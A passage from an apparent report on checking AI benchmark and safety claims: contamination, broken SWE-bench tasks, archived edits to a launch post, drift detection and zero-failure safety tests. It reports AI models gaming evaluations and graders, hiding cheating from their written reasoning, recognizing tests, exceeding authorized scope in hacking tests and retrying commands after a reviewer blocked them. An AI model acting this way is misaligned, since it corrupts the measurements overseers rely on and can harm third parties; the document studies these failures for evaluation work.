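ERNIE drops from first to last in the new ranking. The copied text is strong evidence that it had trained on the tests, but the ranking is less reliable, because a model loses credit for every question it reproduced, even those it could have solved anyway. ERNIE's HumanEval score falls from 100% to 3.7% because it reproduced all but 3.7% of the problems, and it solved all of the remaining ones. On the science quiz OpenBookQA, it answered about 97% of the questions it had not reproduced correctly. ERNIE may be nearly as capable as its original scores suggest, or it may have trained on the remaining questions too without being able to recite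 them.

A model may have trained on a benchmark's questions even if checks for contamination find no traces of it. In experiments reported in *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025), contamination raised scores by an average of 8.8% across six benchmarks, and a later stage of ordinary training made it harder to detect.

### Why OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified

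SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI created in 2024 by filtering an older benchmark, had contaminated problems and faulty grading. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on it.

Experienced engineers reviewed 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. The two most common faults could make a model fail even if it did exactly what the description asked. In 35.5% of the 138 problems, the tests required details that the description never mentioned, such as a particular function name. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for extra features. For example, one description covered a single bug while its tests covered three.

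Many developers also train their models on the public software projects that the problems come from. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. For one of them, its written reasoning included details from the project's release notes that were not in the task. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the benchmark. For some problems, each of the three could reproduce the original fix or specific wording from the problem description. This shows that all three had been trained on part of the benchmark, but not how much this raised their scores.

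More recent scores support OpenAI's decision. A model that solved all the problems except the 82 faulty ones would score 83.6%. The best score was 80.9% when OpenAI published its review. Claude Opus 5 scored 97.0% on Vals AI's leaderboard, so it failed only 15 problems and must have passed at least 67 of the 82 faulty ones. A very good programmer could guess some of the unstated requirements from the surrounding code, but passing so many is easier to explain if the model had seen the answers.

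The tests can also be too lenient. *SWE-ABS* (2026) used a language model to write stricter tests for 251 of the 500 problems. The top five agents' scores fell by 14.6 points on average, and all of the top 30 changed rank. Some of the new tests may be too strict, the fault OpenAI found in the old ones, so the true scores could lie between the old and new scores.

OpenAI recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement. It later reported that the best models' pass rate on the benchmark's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. It also reviewed the benchmark and concluded that about 30% of the tasks were broken. According to The Decoder, the description of one broken task specified one space, but the hidden test required two. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* reported that OpenAI withdrew its recommendation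 on July 8, less than five months after making it. OpenAI did not name another replacement.

### Cheating during the test

An agent with tools can sometimes pass a test without doing the task. Hamin and Edelman, writing for CAISI in late 2025, say a model cheats on an evaluation when it exploits a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the evaluator built it, in a way that makes the measurement invalid. In what they call solution contamination, the model finds the answer during the test. In grader gaming, it satisfies the automatic grader without fulfilling the task's purpose.

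The definition doesn't depend on what the model intended or understood, because, as NIST's *Background* explains, a score obtained through a loophole doesn't measure the skill. Loopholes also make comparisons unfair, because a model that follows the spirit of the instructions can score lower than one that doesn't.

Estimates of how often models cheat vary widely. CAISI searched its old test records and found successful cheating in 0.1% to 0.3% of those from two public benchmarks and 4.8% of those from an internal hacking test. It describes these rates as lower bounds. Jain reports in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* that 63% of Claude Opus 4.8's successes on SWE-Bench Pro came from retrieving the existing fix. When Jain's team at Cursor, which sells a coding tool, blocked access to the fixes, scores dropped sharply. These rates are not directly comparable, because the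 63% is a share of one model's successes at its highest effort setting, while CAISI's rates are shares of all records for older models. Still, a cheating rate measured on last year's models is a poor guide to this year's.

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model it checked tried to cheat on its hacking tests at least some of the time. The rate for GPT-5.4 was 14.1%, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less, which suggests that cheating depends more on how a developer trains its models than on how capable they are. AISI believes that none of these attempts inflated its published scores, because its staff read the records of each test before publication.

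### Three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

Cheating had a much larger effect on METR's June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. METR gave Sol over 100 programming tasks (Transformer, *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*) to estimate its main measure, the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes half the time. METR (2026) detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same harness, and the estimate depended on how it counted the cheating attempts.

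| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given; beyond the range METR considers reliable |

Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks. It solves two honestly, fails three honestly and cheats on five. Its success rate is 20% if METR counts the cheating attempts as failures, 40% if it excludes them, and 70% if it counts them as successes. The scoring rule can therefore determine whether tasks of this length fall within the model's time horizon.

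All three rules can mislead. The first underrates a model that could have solved the task honestly, and the last credits a model with skill it never showed. Leaving the attempts out removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. It also makes a model look better if it cheats mostly on tasks it can't do. METR considered none of the three estimates robust. If another tester repeated the work with METR's usual rule and also got about 11 hours, that would not show that the rule was right.

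METR still concluded that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. It based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had provided, so its conclusion relied partly on the developer's own evidence.

### Models that recognize a test

A model that recognizes a test may behave differently than it would with a real user. For example, it might follow the rules more carefully, or deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities. Two independent testers could use different questions and harnesses and still agree on a misleading result if the model recognized both tests.

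METR observed that Sol often showed awareness of its situation and reasoned about the test environment. METR found Sol's open misbehavior reassuring in one respect, because it suggested that OpenAI could also detect worse misbehavior. METR warns that if future models misbehave much less, they may have become safer or may have learned to avoid detection.

Testers can look for deliberate underperformance in the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) states that an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning helped METR conclude that the model was probably not holding back. But this works only if the model writes down what it is doing. AISI found that models often cheated without mentioning it in their reasoning. When AISI asked them afterwards, they did not reliably admit to cheating, and more than half the time they did not describe it as wrong.

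A fall in how often a model mentions being tested is also hard to interpret. Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behavior in AI models, found such mentions in 43% of samples from GPT-5.5 and 16% from Sol, according to LayerLens' *The Score on the Box*. LayerLens, which sells evaluation software, interprets the lower rate as a sign of better concealment, but Sol may instead have noticed the tests less often or written less about them.

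New questions don't solve this problem, because a model can still recognize that it is being tested. METR argues that an ordinary evaluation before release can't rule out evasion, and that outsiders would need deep access to a developer's internal systems to do so.

### Private questions

Developers can't train on questions they have never seen. In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues propose keeping questions and answers private while publishing what a test measures and the evidence that it works. The College Board does roughly this with the SAT, an American college admission test.

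Test questions are harder to keep secret when testing AI models than when testing students. To test a model through an API, the evaluator has to send every question to the developer's servers, where the developer could store it, so a private test can become less private each time someone uses it. If a model's weights can be downloaded, testers can avoid this problem by running it on computers they control.

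The main drawback of a private test is that readers have to trust its owner. Only the owner can read the questions and look for faults, whereas anyone can do this with SWE-bench Verified. Readers also can't check whether the owner chose questions that favor a client or partner. Ellamind's private test of Soofi S has this weakness. The questions can also be expensive. For GDPval, OpenAI has professionals write the tasks and trained reviewers grade the answers, an approach it calls resource-intensive.

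### Fresh and rewritten questions

Questions written after a model's training ended can't have been in its training data, and models can score much lower on them than on older questions. Truong and colleagues recall that GPT-4 solved ten of ten older Codeforces problems and none of ten recent ones. *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt* describes DeepSWE and two other agent tests with tasks that were unlikely to be in models' training data when the tests came out.

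Models can train on questions once they are published, so someone has to keep writing new ones. This makes it harder to compare scores over time. If last year's best model scored 80% on the old questions and this year's scores 70% on new ones, the new questions may be harder. To find out, the tracker would have to run last year's model on the new set, which is impossible if the developer has withdrawn it. New questions in the same format may also favor a model that trained on near-copies of the old ones.

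Testers can also rewrite existing questions and compare a model's scores on the two versions. MaxxBench does this with 89 DeepSWE tasks by changing the requirements or the starting code. When *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* ran both versions in the same harness, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5% and Kimi K3.1 Pro from 83.8% to 68.0%. These drops of 13.3 and 15.8 points could mean the models learned the original tasks too specifically, but the rewritten tasks may also be harder. Giving both versions to people, or to a model known not to have seen the originals, would help separate the two explanations. With only 89 tasks, the difference between the two drops is too small to show that Kimi was more affected than DeepSeek.

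Rewriting tasks takes a lot of work because each one needs a new solution and new tests. Once the rewritten tasks are public, developers can train on them too.

### Reading the transcripts

A transcript records what a model wrote and did during a test. Reading transcripts is the most direct way to find cheating, and it often also exposes broken tasks and faulty tools. It is less useful for finding contamination, since an answer remembered from training can look the same as one the model worked out.

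Agents can work for hours on a single task, so reading their full transcripts takes a long time, and a small sample may miss rare behavior. AISI says the extra checking delays its results. NIST's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends using AI models to flag suspicious passages for people to check. CAISI found that the AI reviewers made fewer mistakes when it gave them the intended solution and examples of what to look for. They still raised false alarms and missed cases, so CAISI combines the verdicts of several reviewers.

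Testers then have to decide which loopholes to close. CAISI now runs its programming tests without internet access, but it still lets models install software and visit approved sites during hacking tests, because human experts need such resources too. Blocking those resources would prevent some cheating but make capable models look weaker than they are.

Outsiders can check a tester's work if it publishes the transcripts. Users discovered that agents could find solutions in the project histories of SWE-bench Verified, then checked the public records to see which scores this had affected. But transcripts also reveal the questions, so publishing them all would ruin a private test. NIST suggests releasing transcripts for a representative sample of tasks and keeping the rest secret, but readers would still have to trust the tester about the tasks they can't see.

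## Archiving claims and repeating tests

OpenAI put the launch post for GPT-6 Astra online shortly after 2 p.m. Eastern time on September 3, 2026, took it down, and republished it later that afternoon with some different scores. In *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, Forlini (2026) reconstructed the edits for Fortune from versions saved by the Internet Archive, a nonprofit that stores dated copies of web pages. Without those copies, someone who first opened the post the next day could not have known that the scores had changed.

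Tracking a developer's benchmark or safety claim over time means saving what the developer published and retesting the model, because both the published claim and the model behind a product name can change.

### Edits to the Astra launch post

| Result in the post | First copy, 2:23 p.m. | Copies from about 5:20 p.m. | Evening of September 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination rate, Astra (lower is better) | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
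| Hallucination rate, GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.8% | 78% | 83% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% | 80.5% | 83% |
| ExploitBench (OpenAI's internal version), GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.5% | 11.5% | 11.5%, under review |

The first five copies, the last from 3:11 p.m., all list Astra's hallucination rate as 4.2%. OpenAI announced the post on X at 3:32, but the link returned an error for many people until late afternoon, so most early readers probably saw the 2% version. In that version Astra hallucinated about a fifth as often as Sol, compared with about a third as often in the first and latest versions.

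Astra's FrontierMath score stayed at 97.6% throughout, but its lead over Fable 5.1 went from about 10 points to 20 and then to 15. All the FrontierMath scores in the post match whole numbers of correct answers on a test of 41 problems. If the test has that many, Astra solved 40, Fable 5.1's score went from 36 to 32 and then to 34, and Sol's score temporarily fell by one problem.

Other edits helped Anthropic. On HealthBench Professional, a medical test, Fable 5.1's score rose from 56.6% to 58.1% and Claude Opus 5's from 54.5% to 56.4%. Raising Sol's ExploitBench score from 5.5% to 11.5% also made Astra's improvement over Sol look smaller. OpenAI told Fortune that it might restore the 5.5% because the 11.5% came from a reasoning level that customers couldn't buy. The post's table now lists 5.5% again, and the footnote with the 11.5% doesn't mention the reasoning level. Astra's coding score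 rose by 0.2 points, too little to matter.

OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations have "noise within a few percentage points", depending on the version of the model, the harness and the run. It said it had made fixes so that the scores reflected its best estimates. Different research teams calculate the scores and send them to a central team for publication, which would explain some late corrections.

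The explanation fits some edits better than others. A one-problem change in Sol's mathematics score is well within the normal variation between runs. Fable's loss of four problems could also be chance. If Fable had a 50% chance of solving each of ten of the 41 problems and its results on the rest never changed, two runs would typically differ by about two problems, and a difference of four would be unusual but not extraordinary. However, OpenAI usually takes rivals' scores from published leaderboards, so it may instead have switched to another entry.

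Both models' hallucination rates fell together and later returned to exactly their old values, which would rarely happen in new runs of a noisy test. OpenAI more likely replaced one set of results with another and then restored the first, perhaps because it had two versions of the test or its grader. Outsiders can't check this from the system card. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, the Stanford researchers whom Fortune consulted, noted that the card doesn't even give the number of test items.

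The copies prove that OpenAI published each score and show roughly when each change was made. They don't show who made the edits, whether anyone had run a new test, or whether someone chose a score because it looked better. The two most flattering edits appeared in the version that most people read first, which is suspicious, but OpenAI reversed one completely and the other partly within about a day, perhaps after its own checks or because reporters were asking. OpenAI's explanations for taking down the first version don't clarify why the scores changed. It blamed a software bug, then an internet outage, and finally said that it couldn't disclose the reason but that the scores had nothing to do with it.

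Copies of web pages also have gaps. The Internet Archive has no copy of the post from the two hours after 3:11 p.m., so any score OpenAI published and replaced in that time is lost. It also never had the draft OpenAI sent to journalists, which contained a different ARC-AGI-3 score. A tracker can miss fewer changes by saving important pages every few minutes on launch day, but only the developer can explain why a score changed. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI told Fortune that companies should say what changed in a test whenever they revise a score, much as OpenAI lists its changes to the Astra system card.

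### What a useful record contains

A saved page preserves a claim, but thousands of saved pages are hard to compare. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) describes a common format for test results and a public database that uses it. By May 2026 the database held more than 200,000 results for 22,235 models. It also supplies the results for *Evaluation Cards*, the EvalEval Coalition's site for reading and comparing them.

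Each record covers one run of one evaluation. It includes who ran the test, whether they developed the model, and where the result came from. It also lists the model, the service or software that ran it, settings such as the temperature, and how to read the score. A score of 0.31 is good if it measures toxic output but bad if it measures solved programming tasks. A separate file can hold the individual questions, answers and grades.

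Contributors can submit incomplete records. If a source doesn't give the temperature, the record marks it as missing instead of using a default. EvalEval Coalition's *A reporting layer for AI evaluations* states the same rule for scores, so an unpublished score stays an empty cell. Later readers could mistake an estimate for the developer's own claim.

The database also keeps conflicting results. LLaMA 65B, an early Meta model, has scores of both 63.7 and 48.8 on the knowledge test MMLU. Researchers traced the difference to the harness, the software used to run the test. The database keeps both records and shows the harness for each. Keeping only the most recent score, or averaging the two, would hide how much the harness affected the result.

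Nobody may overwrite a record once the database has accepted it. To fix a mistake, a contributor adds a new record, and the old one then points to its replacement. If the original source was faulty, maintainers mark the record as retracted and give a reason, but they don't delete it. Anyone who used the old score in an analysis can therefore still find it. The rules for corrections and retractions are still a proposal, since no one had disputed a contribution by the time Batzner and colleagues wrote them. The EvalEval Coalition's *Evaluation Cards for Evaluation Researchers* similarly promises no retroactive edits and advises researchers to cite the date of the snapshot they used.

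The same approach would work for a developer's edits. The three versions of Astra's hallucination rate could look like this:

| Field | First record | Second record | Third record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy saved | September 3, 2:23 p.m. | September 3, 5:20 p.m. | September 4, evening |
| Score (lower is better) | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
| Evaluator | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Number of test items | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
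| Reason for change | – | Not reported | Not reported |
| Status | Replaced by second | Replaced by third | Current |

People most often leave the individual answers out of a record, but these can reveal problems that a total score hides and explain why two runs of a test scored differently. Batzner and colleagues reran 14 tests from HELM, a collection of benchmarks maintained at Stanford, on three models and compared their results with the official ones answer by answer. On one reasoning test, the official answers from an open model called Pythia were blank and had scored zero. In the new run, the model wrote answers, and some were right. On another test, the two runs used different questions even though both had followed the same procedure, because an update to the data-processing software had changed the order of the rows.

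### Missing settings

The EvalEval Coalition found that 96.5% of results lack a basic setting. Every result needed to include the temperature and the limit on the length of the model's output, and results for agents also needed a description of the evaluation plan and the limits placed on the agent. The output limit was missing from 95.6% of results and the temperature from 93.9%. No result on an agent benchmark included the two extra items. Of 213 results for GPT-5, only 11 had both basic settings.

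In the 180 combinations of model and benchmark with results from both developers and outsiders, the developers' entries contained 0.0% of the basic settings on average, compared with 16.6% for the outsiders' entries.

The 0.0% probably makes developers look more secretive than they are, because it measures only what reached the database. Developers often put settings in footnotes or long PDF files, as Anthropic did with its SWE-bench runs, and a program that collects scores from websites may copy only the number. Outsiders' results more often come from harness logs, which record settings automatically. For some reasoning models, testers can't choose the temperature, so there is nothing to report. Finding out how much developers left out would require reading the original documents for the 180 pairs.

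Even so, the finding matters to anyone who wants to rerun many tests. A reader checking one score can find a setting in a footnote, but a tracker that covers thousands of models needs it in a form that software can read. The two basic settings are also a very minimal standard, because a record can contain both and still lack the prompt, the harness version or the number of attempts.

Developers could solve most of this problem with little work, since their harnesses must already have the settings to run. *Every Eval Ever* provides programs that convert the logs of three common harnesses into its format. A developer with its own harness would need to write a converter once, but it might not want to publish prompts that competitors could copy.

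### Closed leaderboards and withdrawn models

A record can disappear even if nobody edits it. In July 2025 Meta closed Papers with Code, a website that linked machine-learning papers to their code and compiled the papers' results into leaderboards. Hugging Face had retired its Open LLM Leaderboard earlier that year.

The two closures had different effects. Papers with Code mostly collected claims that authors had made elsewhere, so the original papers survive, but someone has to find and compile the results again. The Open LLM Leaderboard ran its own tests on open models, using the same method for each, and models released after it closed have no scores from it.

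Saving the old scores is still worthwhile. One of the converters for *Every Eval Ever* copies results from the leaderboard's second version, including scores on six benchmarks and basic facts about each model. Old results can also answer new questions. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) used results from the leaderboard's first version to check 40 rankings of one model above another. For 11 of them, the test had too few questions to distinguish the two models reliably.

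Rerunning every evaluation would be expensive. Batzner and colleagues estimate that repeating the roughly 230,000 evaluations in their database would cost between $4,000 and $370,000, depending mainly on model prices. They consider the lowest figure unrealistic. The estimate assumes short answers and one run per test, and it excludes tests of agents, which cost far more.

Once a developer stops serving a model whose weights are private, outsiders can no longer check claims about it with new tests, however much money they have. In March 2023, OpenAI gave users about three days' notice that it would shut off Codex, a programming model that many published studies had used. After researchers protested, it kept the model available through a research program. Companies now usually give longer notice, but this only delays the loss of access. The weights of an open model may remain available for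 as long as someone keeps a copy.

Withdrawal also makes it harder to compare models over time. When Epoch AI upgraded its SWE-bench harness, it could measure how much older models' scores rose because those models were still available to retest. ARC Prize can produce the missing ARC-AGI-3 score for GPT-5.6 Sol with its normal memory only while OpenAI still offers the model.

Trackers can prepare for a model's shutdown by rerunning important benchmarks shortly beforehand and saving every answer. If someone later finds an error in the answer key, trackers can regrade the saved answers without the model. Saved answers cover only the questions the model was asked, so it also makes sense to test a retiring model on the newest benchmarks, even if no one cares much about its scores by then.

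Independent trackers would need to know which models are about to become unavailable. *Evaluation Cards* has a field for whether a model or benchmark is active, outdated or replaced, but relies on developers to fill it in. In June 2026 the field was empty for every entry.

### Detecting changes in a model served online

A model can also change while its name stays the same. The company that runs it may compress the weights to save money, update its software, move to different chips, or add hidden instructions. If a developer reports a score in September and an outsider measures a lower one in November, each may be right about the system it tested.

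*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, published in 2023 by Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou, was an early attempt to measure such changes. It compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 on the same tasks. Accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%. The share of programming answers that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%, but largely because the June version put formatting marks around its code. The model hadn't necessarily become worse at programming, so a benchmark can correctly detect a change and still give the wrong impression of what changed.

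OpenAI had openly labeled those two versions as different. Unannounced changes are harder to notice because a tracker has to keep testing without knowing when to look. DailyBench, a 2025 project, ran a set of benchmarks on five models four times a day. Its creator stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day, according to *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025).

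Chauvin and colleagues found a much cheaper way to detect changes to a model. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Some APIs return the logarithms of the highest probabilities along with the answer. They sent only the letter "x", asked for a single token in reply, and recorded these values. Almost any change to the model's weights shifts the values slightly, even if the model would still give the same answers to a quiz.

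The values also vary a little when the model hasn't changed, for example because a company processes requests in groups of different sizes, so the method compares averages. Suppose a tracker collects ten replies in June and ten in July. It averages the value for each possible token in each month and measures how far apart the two months' averages are. Then it shuffles the 20 replies into two random groups of ten, measures the distance again, and repeats this many times. If only 1% of the shuffles produce a distance at least as large as the real one, the p-value is 0.01, and the model has probably changed.

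In laboratory tests, the method detected when a model had received a single additional step of training. At GPT-4.1's prices, using the method to check one model every hour for a year would cost about 14 cents, compared with $332 for asking the model 100 algebra questions every hour.

The team then monitored 189 models hosted by ten companies for more than four months, using a stricter rule to avoid false alarms. They found 37 suspected changes, or about one for every 14 months of monitoring a model. All but three involved open-weight models, which customers might expect to stay the same because the weights are public. They found none in the 19 models from OpenAI. The team asked some of the companies about the changes. xAI and Fireworks did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it regularly makes changes. No company confirmed any specific change, so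 the number of false alarms among the 37 is unknown.

The method needs an API that returns probabilities, and only 23% of the working model services on the OpenRouter marketplace returned them. Anthropic was not among the ten companies. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) avoids this requirement by finding prompts for which two next tokens are almost equally likely. A tiny change in the model can then noticeably alter how often each token appears, so a tracker can detect the change from the replies alone. The study reports that this costs a thirtieth as much as the next cheapest method that uses only replies.

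Neither method shows whether the model got better or worse. A harmless software update can trigger the same alarm as drastic compression of the model. A company could also detect requests that consist of the letter "x" and treat them differently, although it would risk its reputation if caught. The cheap tests are most useful for deciding when to pay for a full benchmark.

### Two cases that Anthropic confirmed

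In August and September 2025, many users complained that Claude had become worse, and Anthropic investigated and confirmed it. Willison quotes the company's statement that an update to the software that runs its models had lowered the quality of some Claude Opus 4.1 responses for 56.5 hours. Anthropic's official incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), lists further problems, including one that affected the older Opus 3. Willison reports that Anthropic eventually attributed the problems to three separate bugs and stated that it never lowers quality because of demand or server load. According to comments collected in InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), such bugs are harder to prevent and find because Anthropic runs Claude on three types of hardware.

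Bugs like these are hard for outsiders to measure because they affect only some requests. If a bug cuts a model's success rate from 80% to 40% on one request in 20, the model's average benchmark score falls by only 2 points, even though the affected users would notice a large drop in quality.

The second case involved Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, in spring 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints about its quality to three changes. On March 4 Anthropic lowered the default effort setting from high to medium to reduce waiting times, and on April 7 it reversed the change. On March 26 it introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning once a session had been idle for an hour, and it fixed the bug on April 10. On April 16 it told the model to keep its final answers to 100 words or fewer unless a task needed more. Anthropic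 had tested this instruction for several weeks without finding a problem, but one test in a wider set it ran later showed a 3% drop, and it removed the instruction on April 20.

None of the three changes affected the API, so a tracker that tested Opus 4.6 through the API would have missed the problems many customers were having. To catch the changes, it would have had to run Claude Code with the default settings. Even that might not have revealed the March 26 bug, because benchmarks normally start a new session for each task and don't leave it idle for an hour.

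The case also shows that a company can miss a decline in its own product. Anthropic started investigating in early March, but at first it couldn't distinguish the complaints from the usual variation in feedback, and its own tests didn't reproduce the problems. Users can be wrong about such declines too, since anyone who uses a model every day will occasionally get several bad results in a row by chance. A regular outside test is therefore valuable, provided it is large enough to distinguish a real decline from chance.

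### The sample needed to detect a 3-point fall

Suppose a tracker wants to detect a fall from 80% to 77% on coding tasks. It accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm when nothing has changed, and wants an 80% chance of noticing a real fall of this size. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a formula for this kind of problem. In its simplest form, the number of attempts needed in each period is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × v / d²

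Here d is the size of the fall, 0.03, and v is the variance of the difference between one attempt before the change and one after it. The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk of a false alarm and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection.

The value of v depends on whether the tracker uses the same tasks before and after the change. If it draws new tasks for each period, v is 0.80 × 0.20 + 0.77 × 0.23, or 0.337, and the tracker needs about 2,900 attempts in each period. If it repeats the same tasks, only the variation in the model's answers matters. Suppose the model has a 50% chance of solving each task in a fifth of the set, and always solves or always fails each of the others. Each attempt then has an average variance of 0.2 × 0.25, or 0.05, so v is 0.10. The tracker needs about 870 attempts in each period, a little less than two complete runs of SWE-bench Verified.

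A tracker that has tested the model for months already has a very accurate estimate of the old success rate. Only the new attempts then add noise, so v falls to 0.05 and about 440 attempts are enough. The following table assumes such a tracker, running 50 tasks a day.

| Days since the change | Attempts | Standard error (points) | Chance of detecting a 3-point fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 3.2 | 16% |
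| 4 | 200 | 1.6 | 47% |
| 9 | 450 | 1.1 | 81% |
| 20 | 1,000 | 0.7 | 99% |

Anthropic's instruction to keep answers short was in place for about four days. If it lowered scores by 3 points on the tracker's tasks, the tracker would have had about an even chance of detecting the drop. The real chance was probably lower, because the drop appeared in only one of Anthropic's tests, and Anthropic doesn't say whether the 3% it reported means percentage points. Daily tests would have run only two or three times during the 56.5-hour problem in 2025.

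Testing for a change every day also makes false alarms more likely. If each daily test has a 5% risk of a false alarm and the days are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) avoids this with e-values, a measure of evidence that the tracker can update after every test. The e-value starts at 1 and grows when the new results look different from the old ones. If nothing has changed, the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, however often the tracker checks. However, the tracker usually needs somewhat more data to confirm a real change than it would with a single test planned in advance.

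The best test also depends on how the model gets worse. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) compared several methods in simulations. Combining all the results worked best when every benchmark declined equally, while looking for the largest drop worked best when only one declined. In the Claude Code case, combining the results could have hidden the problem. If one of ten equally large benchmarks falls by 3 points and the others stay the same, the average falls by only 0.3 points.

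These calculations all assume the standard errors are right. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that the standard errors from typical evaluation software are 40% to 60% too small. If a reported standard error is 40% too small, the true one is 1.7 times as large, and the tracker needs 2.8 times as many attempts. Trackers can check for this by comparing two sets of results from a model they know hasn't changed, such as one running on their own computers. If more than about 5% of these comparisons trigger an alarm, the test is too sensitive, and an alarm about a developer's model is weaker evidence of a change than it seems.

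## Safety test results checked by outsiders

Outsiders can't repeat many of the safety scores in a system card without the developer's help.

Outsiders have difficulty checking safety results partly because developers keep many of the tests private. Some tests contain users' conversations, and others would lose their value if a model trained on them. In OpenAI's launch table for GPT-6 Astra, the tests of computer-use safety, hallucination and attempts to get around restrictions are all internal. An outsider can write a similar test, but if the result differs, the new questions may be the reason.

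Safeguards also change after release. Customers use a model together with software that screens requests and answers. Developers update this software when testers find a jailbreak, a prompt that gets around a model's refusals. If one tester reports that an attack worked in September and another reports that it failed in November, both may be right. Safeguards can also differ between users. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes stricter refusal rules for accounts that seem high-risk, so a tester who sends hundreds of harmful requests may be testing a stricter system than most customers use.

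Some of the evidence is too dangerous to publish. OpenAI reported that Astra had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in a browser and an operating system, but it withheld the products' names and the methods because the flaws might still be unpatched. Running a test can also be dangerous. In July 2026, AI agents in one of AISI's hacking tests targeted real people and organizations. AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 122 attempts at two challenges (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Incident Report*). The attacks failed, and AISI knows of no harm from them.

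### No failures in 300 trials

A test without failures can mean that the model is safe or that the tester didn't look very hard. Suppose a tester gives a model 300 independent chances to misbehave and finds no failures. If the model's true failure rate were 1%, the chance of this result would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%. At a true rate of 2%, it would be 0.2%. By the usual 95% standard, the result rules out failure rates above about 1%, but not lower ones. A model that fails 0.5% of the time could still pass, and it would fail about 5,000 times in a million tasks.

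For other large numbers of trials, the upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials. OpenAI reported several zeros for dots, always-on agents it built on Astra.

| Test of dots | Failures | Upper limit on the true rate, if trials are independent |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit changes of permission during a task | 0 of 17 | 16% |
| Tasks with misleading notifications | 0 of 151 | 2.0% |
| Attacks that an AI attacker kept refining | 0 of 2,638 | 0.11% |
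| Malicious emails sent in bulk | 0 of 16,600 | 0.02% |

The last two limits are probably too low. The 2,638 attacks belonged to 100 chains, each refining a single email, and the 16,600 emails arrived in 100 runs. If attacks in the same chain or run tend to succeed or fail together, there are only about 100 independent trials in each case, and the limit is 3%.

### Astra's scope test

OpenAI's most prominent safety claim for Astra was also a zero result. In a test that OpenAI built and ran, the model went beyond its authorized target in 0% of cases, compared with 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

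OpenAI started with the hardest problems in ExploitGym, an academic benchmark in which a model must break into a target and retrieve a secret string, called a flag. It then planted a second flag as bait, or a honeypot, in the infrastructure around the test. Reaching the honeypot took considerable effort but was easier than solving the assigned problem. A model failed the test if it attacked the honeypot, no matter how many of its legitimate attempts had failed.

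Astra solved the assigned problem in only 1.3% of cases, so it nearly always had a reason to look for a shortcut, but it never attacked the honeypot. In a separate experiment, Astra carried out such attacks successfully when OpenAI told it to, so lack of skill doesn't explain why it never attacked here.

The percentages give an idea of the number of attempts. In a later run, Sol solved the assigned problem 0.3% of the time, which requires at least 286 attempts. If Astra had about that many, its true rate could be as high as about 1% even though its observed rate is zero, or higher if attempts at the same problem tend to have the same outcome. Even so, the difference from Sol is far too large to be due to chance.

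OpenAI reports Sol's rate as 48.2% in the launch table, 55.4% in the system card's main text, and 59.6% in an updated version of the test that it added on September 22. The launch table gives each model's best result at any effort setting, while the other two figures are for maximum effort, so Sol may have behaved somewhat better at a lower setting.

The definition of a failure can make a bigger difference. In another test, an automatic reviewer blocked one of the model's actions, and the model was supposed to accept the decision. Sol's failure rate is 0.29% in the launch table but 5% in the system card. The lower figure seems to count only cases where Sol exploited a gap in the reviewer's setup, while the higher one also includes cases where it retried a similar command. Astra did not exploit a gap or retry a similar command in this test.

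### The system card's revisions

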